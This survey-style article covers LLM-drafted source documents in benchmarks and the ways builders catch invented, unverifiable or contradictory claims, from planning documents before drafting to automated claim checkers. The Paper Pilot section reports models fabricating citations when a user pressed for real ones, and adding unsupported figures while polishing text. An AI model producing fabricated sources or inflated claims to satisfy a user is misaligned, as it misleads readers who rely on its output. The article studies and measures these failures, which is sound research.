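# LLM-drafted source documents in benchmarks: how invented and unverifiable facts are caught

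## Documents written for a benchmark and the errors that matter in them

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to measure and compare large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many items ask the model to work from a text, for example by answering questions about a news article, translating a letter, or summarising a patient's chart. Benchmark builders used to take these texts mostly from the web or from archives. Increasingly, they have an LLM draft the texts and then ask people to correct them, which is called post-editing. But LLMs write false statements as fluently as true ones, and a false statement in the text may lead to a wrong answer in the test. Researchers have published little about errors in these drafted texts. Most figures describe LLM-written questions, answers or translations, often from models now several generations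 old.

A benchmark item consists of a source document, a question or instruction, and an answer key. The source document is the text that the model must read, translate, summarise or answer questions about, and the answer key holds the answers that the benchmark counts as correct. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026), a benchmark of invented patient records, follows one 58-year-old man through three hospital visits. His chart is the source document, the instruction is to list his medical problems, and the key holds three acute diagnoses. The chart contains hundreds of claims, which are single statements that a reader can check separately.

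### Why builders have a model write the text

Privacy is the most common reason for inventing documents in medicine. Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues (2026), in *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models*, an NHS England project, point out that even anonymised records do not always satisfy the bodies that approve research. They instead released notes for 70 invented patients, with 20 to 50 notes each. *LusoClin* (2026) provides synthetic notes in European Portuguese because real clinical text is hard to obtain in quantity. *RealDocBench* (2026) uses real blank forms filled in with the details of invented people where its builders could not redistribute real medical or tax records.

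Real records have a second weakness that would remain even if every hospital opened its archive, because a chart contains only what clinicians wrote down. Park and colleagues argue that when a model names a condition missing from the chart, nobody can tell whether the model reasoned badly or the record was incomplete. If a benchmark's builder decides what is wrong with the patient before any note exists, the answer key does not depend on how complete the notes are.

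Companies, like hospitals, guard their files, so *Generating a Consistent Enterprise* (2026) and *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) both use invented firms. The firm in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, "Redwood Inference", has about 500,000 emails, chat messages, tickets and other documents. Literary tests are limited by copyright. *SAGE* (2026), an evaluation that uses 100 short stories, released its scores but withheld the copyrighted stories, so anyone who wants to repeat the work must first find the texts.

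Drafting also lets benchmark builders create the arrangements of facts that some questions need, such as two documents that disagree or a detail scattered over ten files. Sun and colleagues found it more practical to plant these arrangements than to search for them afterwards in half a million documents.

The last reason is that a model can answer questions about a news story it saw in training without reading the article. To test this, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *NeoQA*, gave GPT-4 Turbo questions from a weekly news quiz without any articles. The model did better on older questions, and its accuracy fell sharply for news from about March 2023 onwards. They therefore had GPT-4o write 1,800 news articles about events that never happened. In *FictionalQA*, a study of how models memorise facts, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) also use invented events. They test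 a model on each question twice, once with the document and once "blind", without it. If the model can answer a question blind, its correct answer does not show that it learned anything from the document.

A benchmark with very few errors can still measure the wrong thing, so LLM-drafted text isn't automatically a good replacement for human-written text. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) compared human-written and LLM-generated versions of reading-comprehension data made by editing passages. The generated edits were mostly valid, and researchers generally preferred them, but the human-written versions were harder for the tested models and produced a different ranking of them.

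### Real-world text and fictional text

Real-world text makes claims that its builders intend to be true of the actual world. Fictional text describes invented people or events. It must agree with itself and with its plan, the list of facts that the builder fixed beforehand, but it owes nothing to the world. Here is a paragraph that a model might draft:

> Ada Morrow won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023, at the age of 61. Her first novel came out in 1990, when she was 28, and she wrote all her books by hand. Nine of her eleven novels take place in the port where she grew up.

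The first sentence is an error in an encyclopedia-style article for a test of general knowledge, because Jon Fosse won that prize, but it does no harm in a short story for a reading test.

The border is less clear in practice. Fictional news still needs gravity and rain, and Glockner and colleagues exclude dragons in their rules for *NeoQA*. They also compare every invented name with Wikipedia, and they pick each next event at random from several incompatible possibilities so that the model doesn't retell a real story with the names changed. Under those rules Morrow would need a different prize, because a model that remembers Fosse would have two answers to choose from in a test meant to measure reading.

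Clinical notes mix the two kinds of text, because the patient is fictional but the medicine has to be right. GPT-4o gave almost every fictional patient in Poulett and colleagues' notes a penicillin allergy. An invented patient can be allergic to anything, so no single note was false, but the collection overstated how common the allergy is. The team now assigns allergies at random, using national rates.

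### Four defects

A false claim conflicts with the world, and it is a defect only in real-world text or in the real-world part of a mixed text. A false claim that the drafting model made up and presented as fact is an invented fact, usually called a hallucination. Other false claims have different causes, such as an outdated source.

An unverifiable claim is one that reviewers can't confirm or refute with the sources and time they have. If Morrow were a real but obscure novelist, the remark about writing by hand would probably be unverifiable, though it may well be true. Whether a claim is unverifiable depends as much on the reviewers' sources and time as on the claim itself, so two careful teams can classify the same claim differently.

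A contradiction inside the document damages both kinds of text. If Morrow's age in 1990 were changed from 28 to 38, she would have been 71, not 61, when she won the prize. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts such contradictions in LLM-written fiction into 19 subtypes. In one example, a patient is Michael Johnson in his hospital file and Robert Wilson on his identity card. GPT-4o, which also drafted the fictional news in *NeoQA* and the NHS England notes, produced 0.71 contradictions per 10,000 words. GPT-5 with reasoning, the best model tested, produced 0.11. Another LLM did the counting, so both figures leave out any contradictions it missed. The number of errors grew roughly in line with length, which matters for long case files.

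Rewriting an existing text carries a similar risk. In *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), an automatic detector flagged continuity errors in 31% of human-written stories and in 45% of GPT-4o's summaries of them. The detector is either strict or often wrong, since it flagged nearly a third of the originals, so the increase from 31% to 45% is better evidence of the risk than the 45% rate alone.

Some contradictions are deliberate. Sun and colleagues plant conflicting documents and ask 20 questions about them, so a contradiction is a defect only if it was unplanned. Agreement between documents is also weak evidence that they are accurate if each was drafted from the one before. Flynt (2026) tested this in *OrgForge*, a simulator of company paperwork, and found that an LLM writing each document from the previous one copied invented facts forward, so the documents agreed with each other but not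 with what had happened in the simulated company.

The fourth defect is an answer key that relies on something absent from the document. Suppose the question is how many of Morrow's novels take place abroad, and the key is "two". The paragraph places nine of the eleven in her home port, but the other two could take place in the next town. This mistake is easy to make when the question writer, human or machine, has seen more of the plan than the reader will. Glockner and colleagues had GPT-4o answer its own draft questions using only the facts it had selected as sufficient, and removed the 1,122 questions (42.5%) it got wrong. These presumably include some sound questions that GPT-4o was too weak to answer. For *OKBench* (2025), human annotators guessed the answer before seeing the article, answered again after reading it, and then judged whether the article exactly supported the key.

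### What counts as a hallucination

Published hallucination rates are hard to compare because researchers disagree about what to count. In machine translation, "hallucination" first meant output unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then applied the word to any statement that the original document did not support, even a true one. As models began to answer questions from memory, many researchers widened it again to cover factual errors.

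*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's input or training data, and treats factual accuracy as a separate matter. If a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, a model that reads it and answers "Paris" has hallucinated, even though the answer is correct. A model with training data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the latest summer host is out of date but has not hallucinated. The distinction is useful to people who build models, but less so to someone building a benchmark with a real-world text, who must remove the Tokyo sentence whether or not it counts as a hallucination.

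Other definitions of hallucination include unverified statements. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, count both factual errors and unverified statements, judged against web documents. Hossain, Ray Choudhury and Alhoori (2025), in *SciHallu*, also count unverifiable content. In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) have a human expert decide and exempt statements that the model hedges.

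Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, propose that every evaluation first name its "reference world", the source that settles what is true. The claim that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street is true if the reference world is a passage from the stories, but not if it is London, where he has no address. The evaluation then labels each claim true, false or unknown, and only the false ones count as hallucinations. This fits drafted documents well, because a text about the real world can be judged against the world and a fictional text against its plan.

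The six error types in a 2024 scheme by Mishra and colleagues show how much the choice matters. The scheme illustrates each type with an example about the footballer Lionel Messi. The shares in the table are for Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023.

| Type | What is wrong | Example | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | One name, date or similar detail | Messi's birthday is 12 June (in fact 24 June) | 55.7% |
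| Relation | The link between two things | Messi acquired the club PSG | 2.8% |
| Sentence | The whole statement contradicts the evidence | Messi never captained Argentina | 19.9% |
| Invented | The thing does not exist | Messi's famous "airplane kick" | 9.5% |
| Subjective | An opinion stands in for a fact | Messi is the best player in the world | 5.8% |
| Unverifiable | No evidence for or against | Messi sings to his family in his free time | 6.3% |

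Counting only false claims would leave out the last two rows, which account for about one error in eight. The model made at least one error in 64.9% of its responses, but these were answers to users' questions rather than source documents, and the rate is from 2023. The error types are still useful, though annotators agreed on the exact type only 60.3% of the time. The scheme does not cover fictional entities in creative work.

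### Which defects matter for which task

Errors in a source document matter least in translation, because a translator has to translate a false sentence as faithfully as a true one. Caswell, Nielsen and colleagues (2025), in *SMOL*, a set of translation training data, suggest that users of such data may not mind factual errors in it. Contradictions are also mostly harmless, unless the target language requires a choice on which the text is inconsistent, such as the sex of a doctor who is "he" in one line and "she" in the next. The reference translation can still be wrong if the person writing it corrects the original without saying so.

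In reading comprehension, the document determines the correct answer, so *SynthDocBench* (2026) describes its LLM-written test documents as "factually non-binding". A false claim does harm only when a model may answer from its training data instead of the document, as with the Olympics on Mars. Contradictions are worse because they make two answers defensible when the answer key lists only one. The worst error is an answer key that goes beyond what the document establishes, because it marks a model wrong for correctly replying that the text does not settle the question.

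Factual errors matter more in knowledge questions than in reading tests, because the model has to answer from memory. If the builder took the answer key from an LLM-drafted article, any false claim in that article can become a "correct" answer. Unverifiable claims are nearly as bad, since nobody can settle a dispute over the key. Articles written for a reading test, where the facts need not be true, are therefore a poor source of knowledge questions.

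In a fact-checking item, the task is to decide whether a document supports or refutes a statement. If the label describes only how the document relates to the statement, the document doesn't have to be true, but a contradiction in it can make it both support and refute the same statement. If the label instead marks the statement as true or false in the real world, any false or unverifiable claim in the document makes the label unreliable.

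### From plan to audit

The builder starts with a plan that fixes people, dates, events and sometimes the answers, and a model drafts the document from it. Software compares the draft with the plan or with outside sources, and reviewers then correct, replace or reject what is left. Some builders stop earlier. The notes that Poulett and colleagues released had passed an LLM check, but no clinician had reviewed the finished set. The reviewers' work is described by the edit rate (the share of drafted units they changed) and the retention rate (the share of drafted items that survived). Neither rate measures how many errors remain, because a reviewer can polish a sentence and miss the invented date in it. An auditor can check the finished dataset to estimate the false-accept rate (the share of accepted items that are defective) and the residual error rate (the share of units in the released dataset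 that are still defective). The auditor can also plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, to estimate reviewer sensitivity, the share of real errors that a reviewer finds. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 seeded errors has an estimated sensitivity of 80%, assuming the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the model's own.

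## Settling the facts before the model writes

A reviewer given only a drafted article has to look up every claim in it. Builders can shorten that job by deciding the facts before the model writes. They can give the model a table of facts to turn into prose, a folder of sources to stay within, or a finished text in which to change a few words. They can also invent all the people and places, so that facts from outside the documents don't affect the answers. Many benchmarks combine these methods.

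### Writing from a plan

A plan can be a table, an outline or a graph. LoCoMo, a benchmark of very long conversations, uses graphs of events in the speakers' lives. Suppose the builder of a reading test wants a short piece of fictional news and fills in six rows:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Subject | The Orrin Bridge, a footbridge in Velden |
| Date of closure | 3 June |
| Reason | A crack in the north pillar |
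| Who found it | Lena Dorsay, the town engineer |
| Length of repairs | Six weeks |
| Replacement | A free ferry every 20 minutes |

The model receives the table with an instruction to use every row and add nothing. It might return this:

> The Orrin Bridge, a footbridge in Velden, closed on 3 June after the town engineer, Lena Dorsay, found a crack in its north pillar. The bridge had passed an inspection in April. Repairs will take six weeks, and a free ferry will run every 20 minutes in the meantime.

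A person or a program can check the report by looking for each row of the table in it. If the model had left out the ferry, the last row would have no match. If it had written "eight weeks", the row on repairs would conflict with the text. The model invented the April inspection, but all six rows still pass, so the report gets a perfect score.

To find the inspection, someone has to start from the report and trace each claim back to its source. This is harder than checking that each row of the table appears in the report, because someone first has to read the report and list its claims. It also takes judgement. A sentence about the bridge reopening in mid-July would match no row, but it would follow from the closing date and the length of repairs if work began at once.

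The added inspection may do no harm in a fictional text, since a reader can still answer every planned question. But some reading tests include questions that the text should not answer, such as when the bridge was last inspected. The answer key would be "not stated", which is now wrong because the report gives an answer. The inspection might also contradict another document in the same collection, such as one in which a resident complains that nobody has inspected the bridge for years.

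In *RAGEval*, Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2024) completed a plan for each document before generating its text. They used this method to build DragonBall, a set of 6,711 questions about invented company reports, court judgments and medical records in Chinese and English. A GPT model proposes a schema from a few sample documents, listing empty fields such as the judge's name and the defendant's date of birth. Experts revise the schema. Software then picks values for simple fields from prepared lists, and an LLM fills in the complicated ones, such as what the defendant did. GPT-4o turns the completed schema into a document.

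Their published example is the trial of J. Gonzalez, a tax inspector who took bribes. The judge, the clerk and the date of arrest appear unchanged in the judgment. The judgment also includes a case number, XYZ12345, and a reference to "Article 397", though the schema has no field for either. The case number is harmless, but the article number would be a false claim if the builder meant the law to be real and Article 397 covered something else.

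A schema doesn't guarantee a sound answer key either. One question is how many times Gonzalez bent the law, and the key is four. The judgment describes three bribes, of $50,000, $30,000 and $45,000, which add up to the $125,000 in her bank statements. The fourth instance is the manipulation of tax audits, which could just as well be a description of the whole scheme. A model that answered "three" would be marked wrong even though that answer is defensible.

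Zhu and colleagues asked eight annotators to score 420 questions with their answers and supporting passages, and about 95% received 4 or 5 out of 5. Annotators also ranked a sample of the documents against drafts that a model had written without a schema. The schema-based documents came first more than 85% of the time for clarity, richness and safety (keeping out sensitive real-world information). Neither exercise compares a document with its schema fact by fact, and the researchers don't report how many planned facts were missing or how many unplanned ones were added. The richness ranking could even favour a document with invented details, because the researchers define richness as depth and breadth of information.

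The builders expected drafting to lose some facts. A question whose answer was lost becomes an "unanswerable" question. These make up 7.5% of the set, but that isn't the omission rate, because the builders wrote extra ones where they had too few.

Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Summary of a Haystack*, checked their documents for missing and misplaced facts because their scoring depends on knowing which documents contain each fact. In their test, a model reads about 100 documents on one topic, summarises the points relevant to a question, and cites the documents behind each point. They planned the documents from a pool of about 62 "insights" per topic, specific facts such as a student recommending a meditation app called Calm. Each document gets a random selection of insights, and each insight goes into at least five documents. If a document mentions Calm when it wasn't meant to,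 a model that correctly cites that document loses marks.

For the news articles, GPT-4o wrote each text, then searched it for the selected insights and any others from the pool. If an insight was missing or misplaced, it revised the article, up to five times. The researchers read the cases that remained after five rounds and found mainly paraphrases and partial details. For the conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote one chapter per insight, with up to ten attempts, and GPT-4o checked only that the chapter contained the intended insight.

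Even the stricter check on the news articles covers only what is in the pool. It would flag Calm in the wrong article, but no step checks for an app that the model made up while writing. This is good enough for scoring citations, but it is weak evidence that the articles contain no invented facts.

Glockner and colleagues checked the fictional news articles in *NeoQA* for unsupported additions. GPT-4o wrote each article from selected sentences of an outline, at a setting that encourages variety. In a second pass, it removed anything the outline did not support, unless the article clearly presented it as hypothetical. In a third, it added whatever was missing. Nothing in the procedure would remove a detail the model invented during this third pass.

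They then used a separate model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, to compare every article with every outline sentence from the same series of events. It found 98.1% of the sentences that belonged in an article. Of those that didn't belong, it judged 92.2% absent, gave no usable answer for 7.3%, and found 0.5% in the article. Each article had about 200 sentences to keep out, so 0.5% is roughly one stray sentence per article, though some of these are probably the checking model's mistakes. As with the haystack articles, this check can't detect details that were never in the outline.

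Such details matter in *NeoQA* because almost 3,000 of its questions ask for something more specific than what is in the outline, and an added detail could accidentally answer one of them. Annotators who checked 100 of these questions agreed with the answer key 87% of the time. However, to make the task easier, the researchers showed them two outline sentences instead of the articles, so the annotators could not have found an accidental answer.

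### Using only supplied sources

A plan for a real-world text has to be true as well as complete. A builder can skip the plan and instead give the model the evidence itself, such as a set of papers, and forbid it to use anything else. Every claim in the draft should then trace back to a source, with gaps marked wherever the sources don't cover the subject. The reviewer can check the draft against those sources instead of searching the web.

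*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) measured how much this rule changes what a model writes when drafting scientific papers rather than benchmark documents. Each assignment was a survey of earlier research, about 600 words on six subtopics, and came with four real papers. The instructions required at least one citation for every subtopic, but none of the four papers covered the last two subtopics.

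In the ungated version, the model could use any literature from its training. In the gated version, it could cite only the four papers and had to write a placeholder wherever those papers didn't support a claim. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, both since superseded, wrote 90 drafts on three such assignments. A program looked up every citation in a public archive, so no LLM judged the results.

| Model and version | Fabricated citations | Unsupported subtopics marked with a placeholder |
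|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, ungated | 0 of 120 | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-4o mini, gated | 0 of 108 | 58 of 60 |
| GPT-5.2, ungated | 34 of 135 (25.2%) | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2, gated | 0 of 60 | 30 of 30 |

Of GPT-5.2's 34 fabricated citations, seven had identifiers that don't exist, and 27 attached the wrong author or year to a real identifier. The zero for GPT-4o mini without the rule is misleading, because that model wrote confidently about all 60 unsupported subtopics and cited nothing for them, which left a citation checker with nothing to check.

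The gated results have a similar gap, because the program confirmed that each cited paper existed and came from the supplied set but didn't test whether the paper supported the sentence. A model can cite a real paper for a finding that isn't in it, and a reviewer has to open the paper to discover this. The rule also doesn't catch errors in the sources themselves.

Jha and colleagues describe their other three tests as preliminary. In one, they gave the models small invented datasets and asked for results that included two quantities missing from the data. Without the rule, GPT-4o mini made up a number for every missing quantity and GPT-5.2 did so for 73% of them. With the rule, the rates fell to 27% for GPT-4o mini and zero for GPT-5.2.

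In a second preliminary test, the models were asked to polish a paragraph that was already accurate and suitably cautious. All 45 ungated revisions and 28 of the 45 gated ones added an unsupported number or a superlative, or removed a cautious phrase. So if a builder has a model polish a document's style after review, someone needs to compare the two versions.

In the last test, a user told the model that the editor would not accept placeholders and wanted real citations. GPT-4o mini then supplied fabricated or forbidden citations for 26 of 36 unsupported subtopics, and GPT-5.2 did so for 2 of 24. A benchmark builder can create similar pressure without meaning to, for example by asking for an 800-word biography when the sources contain enough for 300.

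### Editing a text that someone has already checked

A builder can avoid most of the drafting by starting from a verified text and having the model change a few words. If the original is sound, the reviewer needs to check only the change.

Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) built an early test this way, *SummEdits*, in which a model has to decide whether a summary agrees with its document. They did so partly because existing tests were poor. An annotator checked 101 summaries that an older benchmark labelled accurate but GPT-4 judged inaccurate, and found that GPT-4 had at least partly identified a real error in 80 of them.

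In their own procedure, an annotator read each document with its summary and rejected the pair if the summary had any flaw. Only 58% of pairs passed. GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote many slightly altered versions of each surviving summary. In one version, a method that helps when training data is "limited" became one that helps when it is "abundant". The same annotator marked each version as consistent with the document, inconsistent or borderline, and the builders discarded the borderline cases, about 6% of the total.

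The average version added 3.6 words and deleted 3.5. Annotators could judge each version quickly because they already knew the document. Covering a new subject area cost about $300, compared with an estimated $6,000 for checking every summary from scratch. Agreement between annotators was high, at 0.92 on a scale that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. It was 0.82 with borderline cases included, so some of the agreement comes from excluding them.

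These savings depend on an accurate first reading. If the annotator misses an error in the original summary, every altered version inherits it, including those labeled consistent in the benchmark. The second reading is unlikely to catch the error, because the same person does both. Annotators found inconsistencies in 17.8% of the original summaries that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written.

The edited texts in *SummEdits* were summaries. For two of its ten subject areas, sales calls and sales emails, ChatGPT also wrote the 80 source documents. The annotators compared the summaries with these documents, but the procedure has no step for checking the documents.

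Editing a long source document is riskier than editing a short summary. If the model changes the length of the Orrin Bridge repairs from six weeks to eight, the change is easy to see, but a later paragraph may still give the old reopening date of mid-July. The reviewer has to find every sentence that depends on the altered fact.

The model must also leave the rest of the text alone. Laban and colleagues tried several LLMs as editors and found that many wrote a new summary instead. A file comparison tool will reveal this immediately. A record of the edits is also useful because some benchmarks contain errors that a reviewer should not correct, such as the deliberately false documents in DelegSearchBench.

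### Inventing the whole world

When all the people and places are fictional, reviewers don't need to look them up. *PhantomWiki* (2025) uses a program to generate a random population with family trees and personal facts, and then encyclopedia-style articles and questions about them. The tested model receives only the articles. The builders can generate a new population at any time, so a model gains little from having seen an old one in training.

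Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, borrowed the structure of the real world instead, using connected facts from Wikidata, a public database. They renamed every person, place and organisation and moved the dates forward by 39 years. Mumbai became Crescendo, and the science-fiction writer Robert Silverberg became Yardley Raleth Quor. GPT-5 mini wrote more than 6,000 articles about the renamed world. Restoring the real names and dates in a copy of these articles produced a second, matching collection. If a model does better on the real collection, the difference shows how much it relies on what it remembers.

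Writing the fictional version first also reduces additions, because a model has no remembered facts about a country whose name is new. When it writes about Austria, it may add facts about Vienna that aren't in the plan. But this only keeps out remembered facts. A model can still make up something about Crescendo, just as the April inspection of the Orrin Bridge was invented.

Gu and colleagues considered templates, in which software inserts facts into fixed sentences such as "The job of David is a farmer", too simple for a realistic test. Templates do keep anything unplanned out of the text, which free prose cannot guarantee. Early drafts in free prose also sometimes made one person both the son and the father of another when relationships were listed in both directions, so the researchers kept only one direction for each article.

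New names don't always hide a real subject. The researchers left out most measurements, because a height of 8,848 metres identifies Everest even under another name. They also gave GPT-5 mini each renamed article, told it that the text was based on a real subject, and discarded every article whose subject it identified. This test cost $188, and the writing cost $176.

Restoring the names can also go wrong. One sample question from the real-world collection depends on when the French historian Jules Michelet moved to "Arathon", apparently an invented name that the software failed to convert.

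Software first rejected any article that named a person, place or organisation missing from the plan's facts. Two researchers then looked for 798 planned facts in 28 articles. They found 98.8% of them and no contradictions, which puts the contradiction rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. This is good evidence that the articles follow the plan, but it doesn't measure how often they add facts, because the researchers started from the list of planned facts. The software wouldn't have caught the April inspection either, since that sentence contains no new name.

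A published sample article shows why checking real-world text against a plan is not enough. In it, Silverberg was born in Brooklyn and "continues to reside there", although he has lived in California since the 1970s. Wikidata probably listed Brooklyn as a residence without dates, and the model turned this into a statement about the present. The matching sentence about the fictional Quor, who still lives in his native Myrthwood, does no harm. Both sentences would probably pass a check against the planned facts.

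## Checking a draft claim by claim with software

Finding an error like the one about Silverberg's home means looking up each claim in an outside source, and a document of about 1,000 words can easily contain 50 claims. Software can check them first and leave the doubtful ones for a person to review.

Most of these programs split the draft into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, search for evidence, and label the claim as supported, contradicted or lacking enough evidence. A person then looks at the flagged claims. LLMs usually do most of this work, and they can make mistakes at every step.

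Suppose a model drafts this paragraph for an encyclopedia-style article:

> The Forth Bridge opened in 1890. John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it. It took six years to build. Baker sketched the first version on a train. He kept the sketch in his desk until he died.

A checker that worked well would produce something like this:

| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
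| The Forth Bridge, the railway bridge near Edinburgh, opened in 1890 | Opening ceremony in March 1890 | Supported |
| John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed the Forth Bridge | Encyclopedias name both men | Supported |
| The Forth Bridge took six years to build | Work lasted from 1882 to 1890 | Contradicted |
| Benjamin Baker sketched the first version of the Forth Bridge on a train | None found | Not enough evidence |
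| Benjamin Baker kept his first sketch of the Forth Bridge in his desk until he died | None found | Not enough evidence |

The sketch is the sort of detail a model might invent, but it could also come from a biography the search didn't reach.

### Three scores for one paragraph

The basic score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used it to grade biographies written by chatbots, with Wikipedia as the evidence. They gave no credit for a claim that Wikipedia didn't support, whether or not Wikipedia contradicted it. The score for the bridge paragraph depends heavily on that choice:

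| Treatment of the two unverifiable claims | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as errors | 2 ÷ 5 | 40% |
| Count them as correct | 4 ÷ 5 | 80% |
| Drop them | 2 ÷ 3 | 67% |

*FactBench* (2024) counts an undecidable claim as a fraction of an error in its hallucination score. If that fraction were one half, the bridge paragraph would have the equivalent of two errors in five claims and score 60%. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) still uses the strict rule, giving credit only to claims its checker labels "supported" and none to those labeled irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual.

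A factuality score can depend heavily on how inconclusive claims are counted. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had annotators compare 320 claims from LLM answers with Google search results. The annotators found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. The score is 55% if inconclusive claims count as errors, 97% if they count as correct, and 95% if they are excluded.

The search results contradicted only nine of the 144 claims they didn't support. When a model invents a detail, such as a sketch in a desk, nobody has published a denial, so the search finds nothing. A benchmark builder who removes only the contradicted claims will probably keep most such inventions.

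### Splitting without losing anything

Min and colleagues split sentences into individual facts because a single sentence often mixes truth and error. In 2023, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences combined supported and unsupported facts. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, used much the same instructions for splitting but searched Google instead of Wikipedia. It also added a step that replaces vague references such as "he" with names.

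Song and colleagues found that SAFE split text into too many claims. It turned a remark about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, including that Longwood House is a place. It also extracted the claim that 3.2 is a number. Because every claim has equal weight, such claims raise the score without showing whether the text is accurate.

VeriScore extracts only claims about events or states that a source could confirm. When the model splits a sentence into claims, it also reads up to three sentences before it and one after, which helps it replace pronouns with names. Three raters compared lists of claims from the two methods and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time.

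For a benchmark builder, missing a claim is worse than extracting a trivial one, because nobody will check the missed claim. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, measured such omissions in 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. They also introduced Claimify, a method that removes from each sentence whatever no source could confirm, resolves ambiguous wording, and then splits the sentence into claims. All the methods they tested used GPT-4o, which also did most of the grading. The researchers checked that grading on small samples.

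| Method | Extracted claims that follow from the text | Checkable details captured | Uncheckable details left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |

VeriScore is conservative and missed 44% of the checkable details as a result, while Claimify missed about one in eight. Claimify also drops a whole sentence if the context doesn't make its meaning clear. For example, the statement that AI "has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" leaves open whether both companies did both. Dropping such a statement makes sense when scoring a chatbot, but in a benchmark the sentence stays in the document, so it should go to a reviewer.

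More recent methods of splitting text into claims are faithful but still imperfect. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the original text and 13 that made no sense without it. *ElementCheck* (2026) gives an example in which a model extracted the fragment "Retrieval-based indexing" as a claim. Its method starts from whole sentences and splits them only when a claim is hard to verify.

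### Restoring the context

A clear claim can still lack the context that makes it true. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. If the extracted claim is just "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may find that he opposes healthcare regulations, and the checker will mark an accurate sentence as false.

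Missing context can also hide an error. If the claim about the Forth Bridge became "the Forth crossing took six years to build", the search might return a page about the nearby Forth Road Bridge, which was built from 1958 to 1964. The software would then accept the false claim and cite that page as support.

To measure this problem, Metropolitansky and Larson wrote a second version of each claim with all the missing context added, searched for evidence for both versions, and compared the verdicts. With Google searches, the verdicts differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims, 11.9% of VeriScore's and 12.5% of SAFE's, so better splitting hardly reduces this error.

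### Finding and reading the evidence

Searching for evidence often causes more problems than judging the claim against it. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested this on four sets of claims about politics, science and climate. When they replaced the retrieved evidence with passages that human annotators had chosen, the accuracy of two Llama 3.1 models rose by 14 to 22 percentage points.

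Models can check claims less well with poor evidence than with none. On ClimateCheck, a set of social-media claims paired with scientific abstracts, the larger Llama model scored 19.4 points lower with search results than with the claim alone. On AVeriTeC, where the evidence comes from the open web, search results raised its score by 6.8 points. A stronger commercial model also did worse with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone.

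Usmanova and colleagues suspect that the wording of some claims reveals the correct verdict, particularly on ClimateCheck. An LLM-drafted article probably contains fewer such clues, because the same model wrote its true and false sentences. Good results from checking claims without evidence are therefore a weak reason to skip the search for evidence when checking a draft.

Sometimes the evidence for a claim is on another page. Annotators for Min and colleagues rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* because his Wikipedia page doesn't mention it, although the newspaper's page does. Looking further down the search results helps only a little. In Song and colleagues' study, the top result helped settle the claim 35.6% of the time, and the tenth 13.3%.

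A checker can find the right page and still reach the wrong verdict. Song and colleagues found claims whose parts appeared in the evidence, but not the connection between them. For example, a page might confirm that Baker designed the bridge and often travelled by train without showing that he sketched the bridge on a train. The checker's instructions in *Tracing the Cascade* (2026), a study of errors by scientific agents, address this risk by requiring the model to use only the evidence provided, choose "unverifiable" when that evidence does not address the claim, and copy out the passage behind each verdict. A reviewer can then read that passage instead of repeating the search.

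VeriScore extracted about three claims per 100 sentences from LLM-written stories because it looks for claims about the real world. On fictional news, it might find almost nothing to check and still produce a reassuring report. To check fictional text, a tool has to extract claims about invented people and search for evidence in the plan and the other documents in the collection.

### How much the best checkers miss

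Checkers have become faster since 2024 but still miss many errors. SAFE needs up to 13 calls to a model or search engine for a single claim. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is faster because, after a separate search, one trained model extracts and verifies claims in a single step. Its test labels came from VeriScore, an older checker, instead of people, so agreement with them partly measures how well it reproduces VeriScore's output.

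*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also trains a single model, but this one groups claims about the same person or thing and searches only when it is not confident enough to judge a group directly. After a search, it keeps a short note of the evidence for related claims. The paper compares it with older checkers on FaStFact-Bench, which has human labels for 6,954 claims. The table shows how often each checker labelled an unsupported claim as supported, and its average number of searches per answer across two test sets.

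| Checker | Unsupported claims passed as supported | Searches per answer |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 65.6% | 106.9 |
| VeriScore | 50.3% | 19.2 |
| FActScore | 47.4% | 35.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 42.1% | 0 |
| VeriFastScore | 36.3% | 15.6 |
| EAVer | 35.9% | 3.1 |

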